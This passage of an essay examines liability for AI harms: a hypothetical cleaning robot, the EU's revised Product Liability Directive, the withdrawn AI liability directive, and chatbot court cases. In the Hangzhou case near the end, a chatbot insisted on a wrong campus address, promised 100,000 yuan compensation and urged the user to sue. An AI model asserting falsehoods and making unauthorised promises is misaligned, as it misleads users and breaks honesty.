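| Product liability | The robot was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The robot's maker, the software supplier or both | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect |

The family's negligence claim might still succeed. A robot that needs more confidence before it stops will fail to stop for some real obstacles, so a court might decide that the supplier should have foreseen this kind of accident, even if it could not have foreseen this particular one. The case would then depend on whether the supplier had tested enough.

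Strict liability would spare the family that argument. But as Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out, the contractor would very likely try to recover the money from its suppliers. It might then itself have to prove fault or a defect.

### Proving what went wrong

A real family would not know about the update. Vandals might have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot, or a hacker might have taken control of it. The contractor might have failed to install a newer version, or the employee watching the fleet might have missed a warning. The family would need an expert to examine all these possibilities, using logs and technical documents that often only the maker has.

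Fernández Llorca and colleagues assume that the maker cooperates, but the expert still has difficulty finding the cause of the collision. She might find that the pram was missing from the robot's list of detected objects. This would suggest a fault in the vision software, but the pram might still have rolled into the robot. The system's opacity could make it impossible to trace the collision to a particular input. If a single neural network turned camera images directly into movements, there might be no list of objects to check.

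The unpredictability that makes a robot dangerous could also help its maker in court. If a robot fails to stop for a pram, the maker might show that the same robot stops for the same pram when the light is slightly different, and offer this as evidence that the robot works.

A robot whose model stopped learning before release can still behave unpredictably if the training data covered some situations poorly or if the model fitted its training examples too closely. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider this the more realistic problem because they expect safety rules to stop robots like these from learning in service.

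These cases are hypothetical, so they show how a claim could fail but not how often claims fail. Researchers have since become better at explaining what happens inside neural networks, but this helps a family only if its expert can access the network.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has dealt with some of these difficulties in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so developers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

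The new rules cover products that firms first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. That date is also the deadline for member states to write the new rules into national law. The original wording, "after 9 December 2026", excluded that day, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December 2026".

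Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The adopted text's recitals explain the reasons for the law, and Recital 32 states that a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

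This recital almost directly answers Matthias, who thought it unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a machine learned after it left the factory. But recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, and this one is about products that learn or gain new features after sale. If the cleaning robot had stopped learning, the family could still rely on the general test, because the public can reasonably expect a street-cleaning robot not to hit a parked pram, whatever is behind it.

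The directive also makes a defect easier to prove:

- If the family can make its claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Hitting a parked pram might count too.
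- If the case is still too complex to prove in the usual way, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. It does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption. It also has a "development risk defence" if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not the maker's own knowledge, so a firm gains nothing by avoiding research into its product. The defence would probably fail for the robot, because researchers already knew that vision systems can miss objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

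The defence could succeed for the first of what Downer calls epistemic accidents, which happen when a well-founded belief turns out to be false. An expert group set up by the European Commission had suggested making the defence unavailable for systems whose behaviour after sale is hard to foresee, but the directive keeps it. Member states may retain existing laws that exclude the defence, or introduce new ones that exclude it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so.

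Makers can normally also argue in their defence that the defect arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software still under their control, and the directive treats a product as under the maker's control while the maker can update it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could therefore rarely use this defence.

Under the directive, if the robot's maker and the software supplier are both liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the family. If vandals with stickers helped to cause the collision, that does not reduce the compensation for a defective robot.

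For organisations that use AI in offices, the limits of the directive matter more. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim. If a fraud model wrongly stopped a woman's benefits, or a biased system rejected a job applicant, neither person would get compensation under the directive.

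A deployer that only uses somebody else's product is not liable under the directive. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second law would have helped with some claims that the first does not cover. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's proposal of September 2022 was milder. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume a causal link in some claims and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

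The presumption linked somebody's fault to the harm, so it would not have helped the family if everyone had been careful. It could have helped if the contractor had carelessly ignored an update but the family could not prove that this caused the collision.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal. In May the Parliament's consumer protection committee called such a law premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. The official reason, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), was that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree. The Commission said it would consider whether to make a revised proposal or try another approach.

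IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. That is an odd reason to scrap it, since negligence claims against deployers now depend entirely on each member state's law. The same mistake by the same hiring system could lead to compensation in one country and not in another.

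### Companies that blamed their chatbots

Courts have already had to decide whether a deployer is liable for what its AI system tells people. In the best-known case, from Canada, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He applied in less than a week, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

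CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* describes a February 2024 ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and awarded the customer, Moffatt, 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

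The tribunal applied negligence law and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But it also said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, which sounds more like strict liability. The distinction would matter to a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and still got a rare wrong answer.

A German case came closer to behaviour that nobody had planned. A beauty clinic's chatbot falsely told customers that the clinic's two directors were medical specialists. According to the judgment, published online by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic's website had never made this claim. The website had advertised specialists among the clinic's current and former staff, so the chatbot may have confused the directors with them. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the false answers as the clinic's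 own conduct and ordered the clinic to stop making the claims. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Later that month a Munich court granted an interim injunction against Google, whose AI-generated search summaries had linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law had long treated search engines leniently because they only pointed to other people's pages. The court held that the summaries were different because they contained claims that appeared in none of the pages they cited. It also rejected the argument that users should have checked the answers.

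Both German orders required a company to stop making false claims but awarded no damages, so they leave open whether a person who lost money would have to prove fault. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) nevertheless sees signs in the Canadian and Hamm cases that courts are effectively holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. In the United States, a court refused in July 2026 to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, but this only allowed the case to continue (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

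A Chinese court took a different view in a case Liang describes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. A user had asked a chatbot about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted the address was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. The court classified generative AI as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to prove fault. It also held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot act as anyone's legal representative.

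These cases are about statements, but an AI agent can also move money or delete files. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it (reported in Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Comparing AI agents to employees only partly supports their argument. An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness without being careless itself, but the law does not recognise an AI agent as someone who can be careless. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. That test works for a payment to an obviously wrong account, but less well for mistakes that no person would make.

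Under a law California passed in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that the defendant may still present evidence about foreseeability. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have expected the AI to act as it did.

### Who should pay for surprises

The main argument for strict liability is that the deployer chose to use the system and the victim did not. Suppose the cleaning robots save the contractor £300,000 a year but cause unforeseeable accidents that cost bystanders £400,000. Under negligence, a careful contractor pays for none of these accidents, so it keeps running a fleet that costs society more than it saves. If it had to pay for all of them, it would look for safer robots or return to manual cleaning.

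The contractor would only have to estimate the yearly total of accidents, not foresee any particular one, and an insurer could make that estimate after a few years of claims. A new system has no past claims, and an update can make old figures useless, so insurers might charge a great deal or refuse cover. The Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and that fault-based liability lets courts examine what each party did.

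Strict liability can discourage an organisation from choosing the safer option. In the earlier example, a hospital's doctors would miss 60 cancers and an AI tool would miss 20. Suppose 15 of the doctors' mistakes would be negligent and each successful claim costs £100,000. The hospital would pay £1.5 million if it relied on doctors. If it used the tool and were strictly liable for every missed cancer, it would pay £2 million, although 40 more patients would get a correct diagnosis.

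This is a good argument against making organisations pay for every mistake by an AI system but only for careless mistakes by people. It is a weaker argument against the EU directive, which imposes liability only for defective products. Patients may be entitled to expect a very good tool but not a perfect one, so many of the 20 missed cancers might not lead to liability. The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 2030, including its costs and the availability of insurance, and the evaluation may show whether the directive has kept useful products off the market.

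Critics also object that strict liability can fall on firms with no control over their suppliers. A small clinic that buys a chatbot cannot retrain its model, and may not be told when the supplier changes it. But the clinic can test what the chatbot says about its doctors, limit it to booking appointments, or do without one. Its patients can do none of these things, so it seems fairer for the clinic to compensate them than to leave them with the loss.

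If the cost stays with the clinic, though, the supplier has little reason to fix the fault. The EU directive lets a manufacturer that has paid compensation recover money from others who are liable, though small software firms can agree otherwise with the manufacturers they supply. A clinic that has paid for its chatbot's false statements has to rely on national law and its contract, which a dominant supplier may have written to exclude such claims. Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by giving small deployers a right to recover their losses that suppliers cannot remove in their standard terms.
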